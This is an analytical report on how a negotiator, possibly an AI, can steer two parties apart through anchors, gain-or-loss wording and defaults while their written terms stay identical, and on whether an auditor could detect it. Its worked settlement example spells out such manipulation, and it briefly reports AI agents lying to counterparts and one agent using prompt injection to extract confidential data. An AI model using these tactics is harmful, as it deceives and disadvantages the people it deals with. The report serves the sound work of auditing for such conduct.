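# Identical Terms, Different Presentation: How a Negotiator Can Favour One Party Through Framing, and Whether an Auditor Can Tell

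## One negotiator, two parties and the same written offer

In many negotiations, one central party deals privately with each of the others. For example, a company facing a mass claim may settle with the claimants one at a time, or a mediator may shuttle between delegations that refuse to sit in the same room. The central party hears from everyone, while the others know only what it tells them. Economists have studied since the early 1990s how a central party can use this position against the others. The subject is more important now that software can hold thousands of private conversations at once.

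A party that decides for itself whether to accept what the negotiator offers, be it a state, a company or a person, is a principal. (Contract economists use the word for the side that makes the offers. Here it always means the side that receives them.)

### The case for disclosing everyone's terms

When offers are private, no principal can see what the others are getting. The negotiator can pay one of them well to sign early and leave the rest to face a worse position alone. The obvious remedy is a disclosure rule that requires the negotiator to show every principal the terms it has offered the others. A stricter version also requires the terms to match.

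It is not obvious how much this helps. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2015) studies a problem from competition law in which an established seller tries to keep a rival out of its market by offering each buyer a contract that forbids dealing with the rival. The rival enters only if enough buyers stay free. In an example with numbers made up to fit the model, there are three buyers, and the rival stays away once two have signed. Each buyer then loses 10, because prices stay high, and the seller earns 8 from each. The seller's total gain of 24 is too small to cover the buyers' total loss of 30, but the seller needs only two signatures. It pays two buyers 10 each, pays the third nothing, and keeps 4. The third buyer loses 10 without having agreed to anything. Economists call this divide and conquer, and it can work when all the offers are public.

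Oddly, the strategy fails when the offers are secret. The third buyer expects the other two to sign and keep the rival away whatever the third buyer does, so it would sign for 1. The seller can then secretly withdraw one of the two expensive offers and save 9, which makes the original plan unstable. The argument assumes that a buyer who receives a surprising offer still believes the others received the expected ones. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer reached the same result for warier buyers, who assume that the seller has chosen its other offers to suit itself. When offers are secret, the strategy works only if buyers hold stranger beliefs, such as that a surprising offer must have gone to everyone. The published version, *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017), applies the result for the first kind of buyer to settlement negotiations, among other cases.

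A rule that only makes offers public could help a negotiator that wants to divide people by paying them differently, because much of the theory of such schemes relies on the parties knowing about one another's offers. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, describes a scheme that ranks the parties. The first gets an offer worth accepting whatever the others do, the second gets one worth accepting once the first has accepted, and so on. Requiring the terms to match blocks this. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined a ban on offering different contracts to different parties and found that its effects depend on how eager each party is to trade when the others do.

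Suppose that the rule has both halves, and that the terms are public and equal. The seller in the example now offers all three buyers nothing. Each buyer expects the other two to sign, and would gain nothing by refusing alone because that would not bring the rival in. All three therefore sign away a benefit worth 10 to each of them. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer found that this outcome can arise with public or private offers, however a buyer interprets an unexpected offer. Each buyer is exactly indifferent between signing and refusing, so the outcome holds only because each expects the others to sign. The negotiator can fix that expectation in conversation with each buyer, even though the contract's text does not.

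### An invented example: two claimants and an offer of 80 million

This report uses the following invented case throughout. A company has harmed two claimants, A and B, equally. An AI negotiator talks to each separately and offers each 80 million to settle, in identical written terms. Under the disclosure rule, each claimant sees the other's offer.

Either claimant may hold out instead, with a one-in-three chance of 110 million and a two-in-three chance of 64 million. If the other claimant has already signed, the one who holds out fights alone, and the lower amount drops to 40 million.

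| Choice | Good outcome (1 in 3) | Bad outcome (2 in 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Hold out, the other has not signed | 110 | 64 | 79.3 |
| Hold out, the other has signed | 110 | 40 | 63.3 |

On averages alone, the offer is better than holding out together by less than one per cent of the sum at stake, and much better than holding out alone. A sensible claimant who believes the other is still undecided could accept or refuse, so a small push could change the decision.

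Two similar earlier claims settled at 50 million and 110 million. In separate messages, the negotiator truthfully tells A about the first settlement and B about the second. The offer of 80 million is 30 million above the settlement A heard about and 30 million below the one B heard about.

Suppose that the comparisons work as intended, which depends on how people weigh gains against losses. A signs, and B holds out without knowing that A has signed. A has 80 million, while B has two chances in three of ending up with 40 million and an expected payout of 63.3 million. If the company keeps whatever B loses, its expected bill falls from 160 million to 143.3 million. B heard the more encouraging number, so an auditor who looks for discouragement or pressure would start with the wrong conversation. Comparing the written offers would not help the auditor either, because they are identical.

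### What the written terms leave out

The terms are what each side must do, pay or give up under the deal, as written in the disclosed text. The presentation is everything else in the negotiator's communication, including wording, order, comparisons, defaults, emphasis, timing and tone. In the example, the negotiator presents the same terms differently to each party.

An anchor is a number mentioned early that pulls later judgements and counter-offers towards it. A reference point is the level against which a party judges an outcome to be a gain or a loss. The figure of 110 million could act on B in both ways. As an anchor, it would raise B's estimate of what the claim is worth. As a reference point, it could make 80 million feel like a loss even if B's estimate stayed the same.

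A gain-or-loss frame describes an outcome as a gain or as a loss when both descriptions are true. The negotiator could write to A that 80 million is 30 million more than one similar claimant received, and to B that it is 30 million less than another received.

A default is what happens if a party doesn't choose. The negotiator might send A a reply form with the acceptance box already ticked, and B a form with every box empty. Emphasis is the negotiator's choice of which true facts about the terms to put first, repeat, explain at length or leave in the small print. A's letter could open with the certainty of payment, and B's with the rights B would give up by signing.

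### Different treatment, different results and lying

How the negotiator treats each principal is separate from what each principal ends up with, and either can be equal when the other is not. If the negotiator had told both claimants about both earlier settlements, B might still have held out because B likes a gamble more than A does, and the results would have differed despite equal treatment. Or B's lawyer might already have known about the settlement at 50 million, in which case both claimants might have signed, and the outcome would not have shown that the negotiator treated them unequally. An auditor who looks only at results will wrongly accuse the negotiator in the first case and miss the unequal treatment in the second.

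Lying is a separate matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) records many instances of it in simulated supply-chain bargaining between AI agents. The researchers compared the buyers' public messages with the private reasoning the models wrote before sending them. Some buyers claimed constraints that did not exist. Others called an offer final while planning to keep negotiating, or described a profitable deal as barely acceptable. In each case, what the agent wrote in private differs from what it told its counterpart, so an auditor with access to both can look for the mismatch.

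Every sentence the negotiator sent the two claimants was true. One claim did settle at 50 million, and another did settle at 110 million. One can still argue that the negotiator misled B, since a listener naturally assumes that a chosen comparison is representative. But that charge concerns the selection of facts, and proving it requires a standard for when two selections count as equivalent, which checking for truth does not provide.

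### How far AI already negotiates and mediates

AI agents have begun to haggle for people in small ways. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a November 2026 column in The Business Times, describes how Meta's Muse assistant offered to phone the columnist's internet provider and ask for a lower bill.

The AI company Anthropic has run larger trials on its own staff. In the first, *Project Deal* (2026), its Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Nobody could intervene once trading began. In parallel runs of the same market, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model without telling them. Sellers represented by the stronger model got $2.68 more on average for the same item, against a median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller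 and $38 when the weaker one did.

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of their deals on a seven-point scale, where the midpoint meant fair to both sides, and the average scores for the two models were 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker model in another, 11 preferred their results with the weaker one. This was a pilot with volunteers from one company, and the disadvantage came from the agents' unequal skill, not from an intermediary favouring one side. Still, it suggests that an auditor should not rely on the disadvantaged party to complain.

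Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), published on September 24, was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about their tastes, and agents then traded the books on their behalf. An agent could use that conversation to rank a pair of books in the same order as the employee it represented 61% of the time. Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected the outcome more than the instructions did, which matters for anyone who hopes to keep a negotiator fair through instructions.

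The rules for such agents are unsettled. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, citing an October 2026 Financial Times article, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It also describes more than 180,000 negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents. In one, an agent tried to extract confidential information from its counterpart by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message for the other system to obey.

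In all these trials, each agent worked for one side. Mediation is closer to the case of the two claimants, because a single system deals with everyone. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had human sellers argue with an AI buyer in a simulated dispute over a basketball jersey. The disputes had an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than the human novices did and proposed more trade-offs, but its advantage in finding deals that were better for both sides was only marginally significant. It knew both parties' priorities, but it wrote in a shared chat where each side could read every message. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) also placed its mediator in an open group discussion, with simulated participants. In the hardest setting, a mediator designed for social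 skill raised a measure of consensus by 10.65%, compared with 7.01% for a generic one.

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested an AI system that talks privately with one party before the parties meet. They designed it to run in parallel for everyone in a dispute. Thirty-eight students prepared for an argument between roommates, 20 with the AI and 18 with professional mediators. After eight to ten minutes, the AI predicted what a student cared about with 36% less error than the professionals did.

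The same experiment suggests that tone may affect how parties see a dispute. About 37% of the AI's messages contained affirming remarks, nearly twice the human rate. Students who talked to the AI afterwards rated the disputed issues as slightly more important (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). Bergen and Kraus read this as a sign of entrenchment. The groups were small, and the mediators differed in more than their warmth, so the result does not show that tone was the cause. Tone was easy to change, though, as new prompts cut the share of messages with affirming remarks to about 17%.

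That system had no information about the other roommates' preferences and no stake in the outcome. To divide people, a negotiator would need private access to each of them, information about all of them and a reason to favour one. None of these experiments combined all three. A superhuman negotiator that divides human parties is still a projection, and the evidence on how one might work comes from studies of human bargaining and of much weaker machines.

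## Anchors and gain-or-loss wording

Suppose claimant A hears about a settlement at 50 million and claimant B hears about one at 110 million. Whether A then accepts the 80 million and B refuses it depends on how people judge a sum against a comparison. Psychologists have fitted a formula to the effect of a reference point, so the example can be worked through in numbers. Anchoring has no formula as widely used, but many more bargaining experiments have tested it.

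### How a reference point can reverse a decision

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people judge an outcome by how far it is above or below a reference point. A change matters less to them the further it is from that point, so an increase in a gain from 10 to 20 matters more than one from 110 to 120. Losses also matter more to them than gains of the same size.

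Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the strength of both tendencies. Over three one-hour sessions, 25 graduate students chose between gambles and various sure sums, which showed how much each gamble was worth to them. The median student valued an even chance of winning $100 at $36, well below its average payoff of $50, but considered an even chance of losing $100 only as bad as a certain loss of $42. That student would therefore accept less than $50 to avoid the gamble over gains, but would rather gamble than accept a certain loss of $50.

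The function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to these choices gives the value v of an outcome that lies a distance x from the reference point:

- for a gain, v = x^0.88
- for a loss, v = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent of 0.88 makes each additional unit count for slightly less, and the multiplier of 2.25 makes losses count for more than equal gains. Both figures are medians across the students.

Suppose that each claimant takes the settlement they heard about as the reference point and believes the other has not yet signed. A's reference point is 50 million, so signing is a gain of 30 million, with a value of 30^0.88 = 19.9. Holding out brings A either 110 or 64 million, which are gains of 60 and 14 million with values of 36.7 and 10.2. Their probability-weighted average is 19.0. B's reference point is 110 million, so signing is a loss of 30 million, while holding out brings either no loss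 or a loss of 46 million.

| Claimant | Sign for 80 | Hold out and get 110 (1 in 3) | Hold out and get 64 (2 in 3) | Average for holding out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reference point 50 | 19.9 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 19.0 | Sign |
| B, reference point 110 | −44.9 | 0 | −65.4 | −43.6 | Hold out |

The reversal comes from the fading sensitivity. For A, 80 million is halfway from 50 to 110 in money but provides more than half of the value (19.9 out of 36.7), so the rest is not worth the risk. B's possible loss of 46 is more than one and a half times the certain loss of 30 but feels less than one and a half times as bad, so a two-in-three chance of it is easier to bear than the certain loss.

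Loss aversion, which the multiplier of 2.25 represents, does not contribute to the reversal because B sees no outcome as a gain, so the multiplier applies to both options and cancels out. Tversky and Kahneman saw a similar effect in an experiment. When a gamble could end in a gain or a loss, students wanted the possible gain to be about $62 larger to make up for a possible loss that was $30 larger. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to every outcome, so that nobody could lose anything, the students wanted only about $29 more.

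A negotiator that wanted a signature could use loss aversion by getting A to think of the 80 million as already A's own. With a reference point of 80, signing has a value of zero, while holding out offers a possible gain of 30 against a likelier loss of 16. The formula gives that gamble a value of −10.6. A would then value holding out the same as a certain 74.2 million, compared with 78.4 million when the reference point is 50. Phrases such as "your 80 million" or "the sum set aside for you" might be enough to shift the reference point, and neither mentions another settlement.

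### How robust the calculation is

The margins in the table are small, and they are based on the choices of 25 students over sums of no more than $400. B refuses only if the exponent is below about 0.95. A claimant whose response to money is closer to proportional would sign under either reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman found considerable differences between individuals. The formula shows how a comparison could lead two similar people to opposite decisions, but an auditor can't use it to tell whether a given comparison did.

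The calculation also leaves out probability weighting, the theory's account of how people misjudge odds. Tversky and Kahneman found that people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and high ones. With their estimates included, holding out is worth 19.1 to A, almost the same as before. For B it improves from −43.6 to −36.8, because B underweights the two-in-three chance of the bad outcome. The simpler version therefore understates B's reluctance to sign.

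B's belief about A matters much more than either refinement. If B knew that A had signed, the bad outcome would be 40 million, and the value of holding out would fall to −63.1. B would then sign, even with 110 million as the reference point. A comparison can tip a close decision, but here it can't make fighting alone look attractive. B will hold out after A has signed only if the negotiator uses the comparison and B doesn't know that A has signed.

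### How equal first offers lead to different deals

The same formula gives the lowest sum each claimant would accept, which is 78.4 million for A and 81.0 million for B. The comparisons created this difference of about 2.5 million between two claimants with the same injury and prospects. A would accept an offer between those sums, and B would reject it.

The negotiator could then raise B's offer to 82 million, in which case B signs and ends up 2 million ahead of A, or let the offer lapse once A has signed, which leaves B to fight alone. The higher comparison helps B in the first case and harms B in the second, although the initial offers are the same in both. A rule requiring later offers to match would prevent the raise to 82 million but not the lapse.

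Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie found that an opening offer can change how people respond to the same final terms. In their experiment, which Orr and Guthrie describe in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, students imagined a dispute with the seller of a defective car. All received a final settlement offer of $12,000, but some had first been offered $2,000 and others $10,000. Those first offered $2,000 were more likely to accept the final offer. Korobkin and Guthrie's explanation was that the low opening offer had led students to expect little, so $12,000 seemed generous.

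### Evidence on anchors

An anchor can influence an estimate even when it carries no information. In an early experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The group that saw 10 estimated 25%, and the group that saw 65 estimated 45%.

Psychologists disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop at the first plausible value. Another is that people briefly consider whether the number could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler tested whether the number alone was enough by asking people whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than 150 metres. The figure then influenced estimates of the gate's height much more than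 of its width, which suggests that people had been thinking about tall things and not just about 150. Similarly, a claimant who hears about a settlement at 110 million may start listing the ways their own case resembles it.

Another, simpler explanation is that people assume a speaker has a reason for mentioning a number. This can't explain anchoring by the wheel of fortune or, as Orr and Guthrie add, by someone the listener distrusts, as is common in negotiation. But it fits a mediator or settlement administrator rather well, because the parties are inclined to trust them.

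Bargaining experiments mostly use first offers as the anchor. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments in which whichever side made the first offer got the better deal, both face to face and by e-mail. The advantage disappeared when the other side concentrated on its own target, the opponent's alternatives to a deal, or the worst price the opponent would accept. A negotiator could therefore treat two parties unequally by encouraging only one of them to think about its own target before anyone names a number.

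Orr and Guthrie pooled 19 results from simulated negotiations and found a correlation of 0.497 between the anchor and the final outcome. They interpret this to mean that each extra dollar in the opening figure adds about 50 cents to the final price. This holds only if opening figures and final prices have the same spread, which a correlation does not show. All 19 correlations were 0.30 or higher and only one came from an unpublished study, so weaker results may not have been published. Orr and Guthrie calculated that it would take 113 studies with no effect to make the overall result statistically insignificant.

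One experiment in their sample resembles the case of the two claimants because its anchor also concerned a different transaction. Business students negotiated over a used truck after a tip that the seller could get $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000 from someone else. The average price rose from $18,110 with the lowest tip to $19,733 with the highest, or about 32 cents for each extra dollar in the tip. Some of that increase may have been reasonable, since a seller with a better alternative can hold out for more. An earlier settlement may also reasonably influence a claimant, since it is some evidence of what a court might award or a company might pay.

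The largest review, *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025), combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who opened ambitiously did better than those who opened moderately by 1.14 standard deviations, a very large effect by the standards of psychology. The effect varied a great deal between studies, and in some settings an ambitious opening probably gains nothing. It also shrank as the number of issues grew, so anchors work best in disputes over a single sum, such as the claimants'.

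Ambitious first offers also led to more failed negotiations and left the people who received them less satisfied. Both effects were about 0.4 standard deviations, although the figure for failures comes from only seven studies. In two further experiments with 2,121 people, Petrowsky and colleagues measured eight possible mechanisms together. Thoughts consistent with the first offer explained its pull on counter-offers, while anger explained the failures and the dissatisfaction.

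The anger might help an auditor, since angry people complain. But Petrowsky and colleagues excluded anchors from outside the bargaining, such as third-party estimates, and the two settlements are anchors of that kind. A true statement about what another claimant received is not a demand, so it may give B little reason to be angry with the negotiator.

### Taking on the other side's frame

People may not adopt the reference point a negotiator suggests. De Dreu, Emans and van de Vliert (1992), in *The Influence of Own Cognitive and Other's Communicated Gain or Loss Frame*, studied when they do. They led some negotiators to see their prospects as gains and others to see them as losses. The opponent then communicated a gain frame, a loss frame or neither. Negotiators with a gain frame switched to a loss frame when the opponent spoke of losses, but those with a loss frame did not switch when the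 opponent spoke of gains.

A follow-up with 107 undergraduates supported this. In *Effects of gain-loss frames in negotiation*, De Dreu and colleagues (1994) found that people made lower demands and larger concessions when the other side talked about gains than when it talked about losses. The effect was strongest among people who already saw their own prospects as gains. They also found that people who thought their opponent was facing losses considered that opponent more cooperative, and that these people demanded more and conceded less.

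If the asymmetry holds outside the laboratory, it is easier to talk someone into holding out than into signing. Both claimants have already suffered harm, so they may see any settlement as partial repair of a loss. A may therefore not be moved by a letter about gaining 30 million more than someone else, while B needs less persuasion. Loss wording may also change how a party approaches the whole dispute. *Linking Frames in Negotiations* (Schweitzer and DeChurch, 2001) found that negotiators with a loss frame became more intent on winning.

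Gain-or-loss wording may affect people differently in different languages. In *Foreign language effect in negotiations* (Lee, Elfenbein and Bottom, 2024), 246 Korean–English bilinguals bargained with a computer program that they believed was a person. The wording had no significant effect on the offers of those who used their foreign language. But the difference between the foreign-language and native-language groups wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that using a foreign language protects people from framing. Still, the result gives an auditor a reason to check which language each party negotiated in.

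### Whether incomplete descriptions explain the effect

The best-known demonstration of framing is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagined that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that the safe programme would save 200 people, while the risky one had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the safe programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the safe programme, while the risky one had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the safe programme, although the outcomes were the same.

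Critics have objected that the two versions don't give the reader the same information. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" leaves out the survivors. The description of the risky programme includes both the good and the bad outcome. If these gaps cause the effect, an auditor can easily remedy it by requiring complete descriptions.

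DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested this objection with 906 people online and 521 students. They wrote nine versions of the options for each frame, mentioning the good outcomes, the bad ones or both, and compared every gain version with every loss version. The framing effect grew, vanished or reversed depending on the pairing, so the objection is partly right. They also concluded that prospect theory can't account for this variation, which is another reason to treat the calculation for A and B as an illustration.

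Yet some framing effect remained when both options were described in full, a surprising result that came from only 97 participants. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports a replication with 1,697 people who closely matched the US census. The effect appeared again among the 477 who chose between fully described options. The only theory that fitted all the results was a revised version of one based on whether the outcomes stated in the text are good or bad.

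A completeness rule would therefore help, because the negotiator would have to tell both claimants about both settlements, but it wouldn't be enough. The negotiator could still describe the offer to A as a gain over the lower settlement and to B as a loss compared with the higher one. DeKay's result gives some reason to expect that the wording would still matter, though DeKay didn't study settlement offers.

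### Whether professionals are immune

Lawyers represent claimants in a large case and diplomats represent states, and their experience might protect the parties from framing. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments in Norway with 1,337 people: financial advisers at a trade union, leaders in local government, leaders at a hospital, and a mixed group of employees and leaders. The advisers considered a pension investment, and the two groups of leaders considered layoffs, a current issue during the pandemic. Every participant answered a gain version and a loss version, in random order.

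In all four experiments, people took more risks when the problem was worded in terms of losses, even though each person saw both versions and could have noticed the similarity. Mayiwar had some participants decide for themselves and others decide for someone else, and found no consistent difference, so a representative who decides on a client's behalf may be no less affected by the wording than the client. The choices were hypothetical. Mayiwar also modelled the problems on the disease problem, so incomplete descriptions may have contributed to the effect.

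Anchors affect professionals too. In a study that Orr and Guthrie describe, trial judges read about a car accident and decided how much compensation to award. Some were told that the plaintiff's lawyer had demanded $10 million in settlement talks, a figure judges are supposed to disregard. The median award among these judges was $1 million, compared with $700,000 among judges who were given no figure. German judges' sentences averaged nearly 30 months when the prosecutor asked for 34 months, and less than 19 months when the prosecutor asked for 2 months.

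Results for insurance professionals are mixed. In one study, they read about a claim for minor injuries under a policy with a limit of either $150,000 or $500,000. Nobody recommended paying the full limit, but the median recommendation was $50,000 with the lower limit and $60,000 with the higher one. Another study of insurers found no significant anchoring effect.

Across simulated negotiations, Orr and Guthrie found a correlation of 0.37 between anchor and outcome for experienced negotiators, compared with 0.497 overall. Few studies had included experienced negotiators, and the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. The correlation was similar, at 0.38, when negotiators had good information about the other side's position. An experienced and well-informed lawyer is probably harder to anchor than a novice, but an auditor shouldn't assume that having a lawyer protects a party from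 anchoring.

### Anchored AI buyers

Parties may also send AI agents to negotiate for them, and those agents can respond to anchors too. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated haggling between a buyer and a seller, both language models, over 161 items from online classified advertisements. They instructed the seller to open above its target price in one condition and gave no such instruction in the other. They ran 322 negotiations per condition with each of four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

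Buyers paid more in the anchored condition with all four models. The increase ranged from about a quarter of the gap between the two sides' target prices with GPT-4o to more than two fifths with Llama 3. On a questionnaire designed for human negotiators, the GPT-4o and Llama 3 buyers reported slightly higher satisfaction on average after paying more, while the other two models' ratings hardly changed. In 32 of 50 GPT-4o negotiations examined more closely, the buyer was more satisfied despite the higher average price.

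In an example from Takenami and colleagues, the seller of an apartment opened at $2,550 and settled for $2,150 without the anchor. With the anchor, it opened at $2,750 and settled for $2,450. The buyer paid $300 more and won a smaller concession, yet it rated the process and the relationship more highly. Takenami and colleagues suggest that the buyers were pleased to have bargained the seller down from a high opening, but the smaller concession doesn't fit that explanation very well.

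These buyers were models, so their questionnaire ratings are a poor guide to how people would feel. In Petrowsky and colleagues' review, people who received an ambitious opening offer were less satisfied. A party whose agent reports that a negotiation went well therefore learns little about the price it paid.

Warning the buyer about the seller's tactic recovered only between about a sixth and half of what the buyer had lost to the anchor, depending on the model. Models that reason at length before answering did better, though not always. QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost about a third less to the anchor than Qwen2.5 did, and with a warning it lost nothing on average. OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o without a warning, but a warning halved its loss. All of these models are old now, and more capable ones may resist anchors better.

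Newer models still respond to wording as well as numbers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested models up to the GPT-5.2 generation in supply-chain simulations, including a version in which agents could exchange only numerical offers. When GPT-5-mini bargained with itself, removing the words raised the buyer's share of the gains from 41.9% to 51.3%. With Google's stronger models, it shifted outcomes towards the seller instead. The experiment removed all natural language at once, so it can't show which part of the wording was responsible.

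## Defaults, emphasis and who is said to have proposed the deal

Suppose the negotiator never mentions either earlier settlement. It writes to A that the deal takes effect unless A objects by Friday, and to B that the deal lapses unless B signs by Friday. The sum and the deadline are the same, and each claimant is free to accept or refuse. If both reply, the only difference is that A needs paperwork to refuse and B needs it to accept. If neither replies, A gets the 80 million settlement by default, while B gets no settlement and is left with a lawsuit.

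That difference can be expensive even if it has no psychological effect. Once A's settlement has taken effect, B fights alone, with an expected payout of 63.3 million. If both claimants wanted to settle and both letters went missing, B would lose 16.7 million on average and A would lose nothing.

### Whether a default is itself a term

The negotiator could put a rule about how to accept the deal in a covering letter. The two term sheets would still match word for word, but A would give up a legal claim by staying silent and B would not. That difference seems to need disclosure even if, on a narrow reading, the rule isn't one of the deal's terms because it governs what happens before there is a deal.

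An auditor can ask what each party's position would be if it never replied. If the answers differ, the parties have different terms, and the disclosed text should include the rule for accepting. Otherwise, anything else in the form that encourages one choice is presentation. By this test, the reply form with a ticked acceptance box in the first version of the example is presentation, because A must still send it back and, like B, gets no deal if it doesn't reply.

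In most legal systems silence alone doesn't count as acceptance, so the letter to A may not be binding unless A agreed to the procedure beforehand. But an American class action for damages can bind members who fail to opt out, and diplomats often use a "silence procedure", under which a draft stands unless a state objects by a deadline. Even an unenforceable default could influence A if A believes it is binding.

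### Why people keep the default, and how often

If the auditor treats the Friday letters as different terms, it doesn't have to show that they affected anyone. For softer defaults such as the ticked box, the size of the effect matters more. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out version of a choice, in which the option applies unless people decline it, with an opt-in version. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. An older meta-analysis they cite found that gain-or-loss wording shifted risky choices by 0.31 standard deviations, less than half as much.

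The results varied a lot around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Defaults worked best in consumer purchases and seemed weaker in environmental choices. Real financial consequences made no detectable difference to the effect.

Researchers have proposed three reasons why people tend to keep defaults. The first is that keeping the default usually takes less effort than changing it. The second is that people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, which should matter more if they trust that person. The third is that the default becomes the reference point, so leaving it feels like giving something up. All three could apply if the negotiator writes to tell A that the deal takes effect on Friday. A doesn't have to reply, may read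 the letter as advice from someone who has seen both claims, and may start to think of the 80 million as already A's own.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design involved each of the causes. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like recommendations or like the existing state of affairs, although the second result weakened under a stricter analysis. Effort made no difference, but this is poor evidence that effort is unimportant, because the studies seldom varied how hard it was to opt out. Institutions do vary it. Chile once let people decline to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement. A negotiator could do the same on a smaller scale by accepting B's refusal by e-mail but asking A to send a letter from a lawyer.

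The time available to decide may also matter. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) ran four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, and found that short decision times strengthened defaults that put the desired choice into effect automatically. With longer decision times, the advantage of these defaults was trivial or absent. The experimental setting is very different from that of a claimant facing a Friday deadline, but the result gives an auditor a reason to check when each letter arrived, since a claimant who hears on Thursday has much less time to decide than one who hears on Monday.

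Telling people about a default doesn't necessarily weaken it. *Transparent by choice*, a 2022 study of defaults on digital platforms, found that people complied more when the platform disclosed the default. This may be because openness makes the implied recommendation more trustworthy. If so, a negotiator would lose nothing by announcing that it had ticked A's box.

### The dispute over publication bias

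*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but not the options. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations in the corrected version of the paper. Defaults were among the strongest nudges, at 0.62 in an earlier version. These averages come from published studies, and journals may be more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. This issue became contentious after the paper appeared.

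Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unfavourable results went unpublished. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.43, and they judged the evidence for that group inconclusive. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for the group was 0.23, and the data favoured a real effect by about three to one. For nudges that only reword or add information, the corrected average was zero, and the data favoured no average effect by about 34 to one.

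A second letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), was also sceptical, but a draft of it named defaults as an exception. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) objected to averaging the effects at all. The largest effect on food choices in the pooled data came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. The smallest came from a menu that moved vegetarian dishes to a separate section. They argued that the average of the two would not help anyone predict the effect of a third intervention. They added that publication bias could also make defaults look less effective than they are, because researchers may not bother to study an effect that everyone already accepts.

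The default studies offer some support for that. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing results, their method suggested that eight studies with larger effects were absent, and adding estimates for them raised the average effect to 0.80. They warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as these do.

*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) is the most useful reply for an auditor. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The corrected averages can be close to zero only because the statistical models assume that true effects spread evenly around their average, which implies many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. Those studies may exist, but the same data would appear if most nudges did very little and a few did a great deal, and the models provide no way to distinguish these explanations. Even in the model that Maier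 and colleagues used, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26.

The argument has since spread to narrower fields. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a sceptical conclusion about climate measures after a similar correction. The evidence of a real effect is better for defaults than for most nudges, but 27 points is probably too high for a typical case. None of these averages can show how a ticked box affected one claimant.

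### Whether people know how to use defaults

If a negotiator sends two parties different defaults, the auditor will want to know whether it could have done so innocently. Zlatev, Daniels and colleagues (2017), in *Default neglect in attempts at social influence*, seemed to show that it could. They asked 2,844 people, including managers and students of law, business and medicine, to steer someone else towards a particular option by choosing which option to make the default. Only 50.8% picked the option they were supposed to promote, about what chance would produce, and practice with feedback did not make their use of defaults systematic. Yet 90.1% of the members of a professional society for decision research had predicted that people would use the default, according to Stanford GSB's *The Power of Doing Nothing* (2018).

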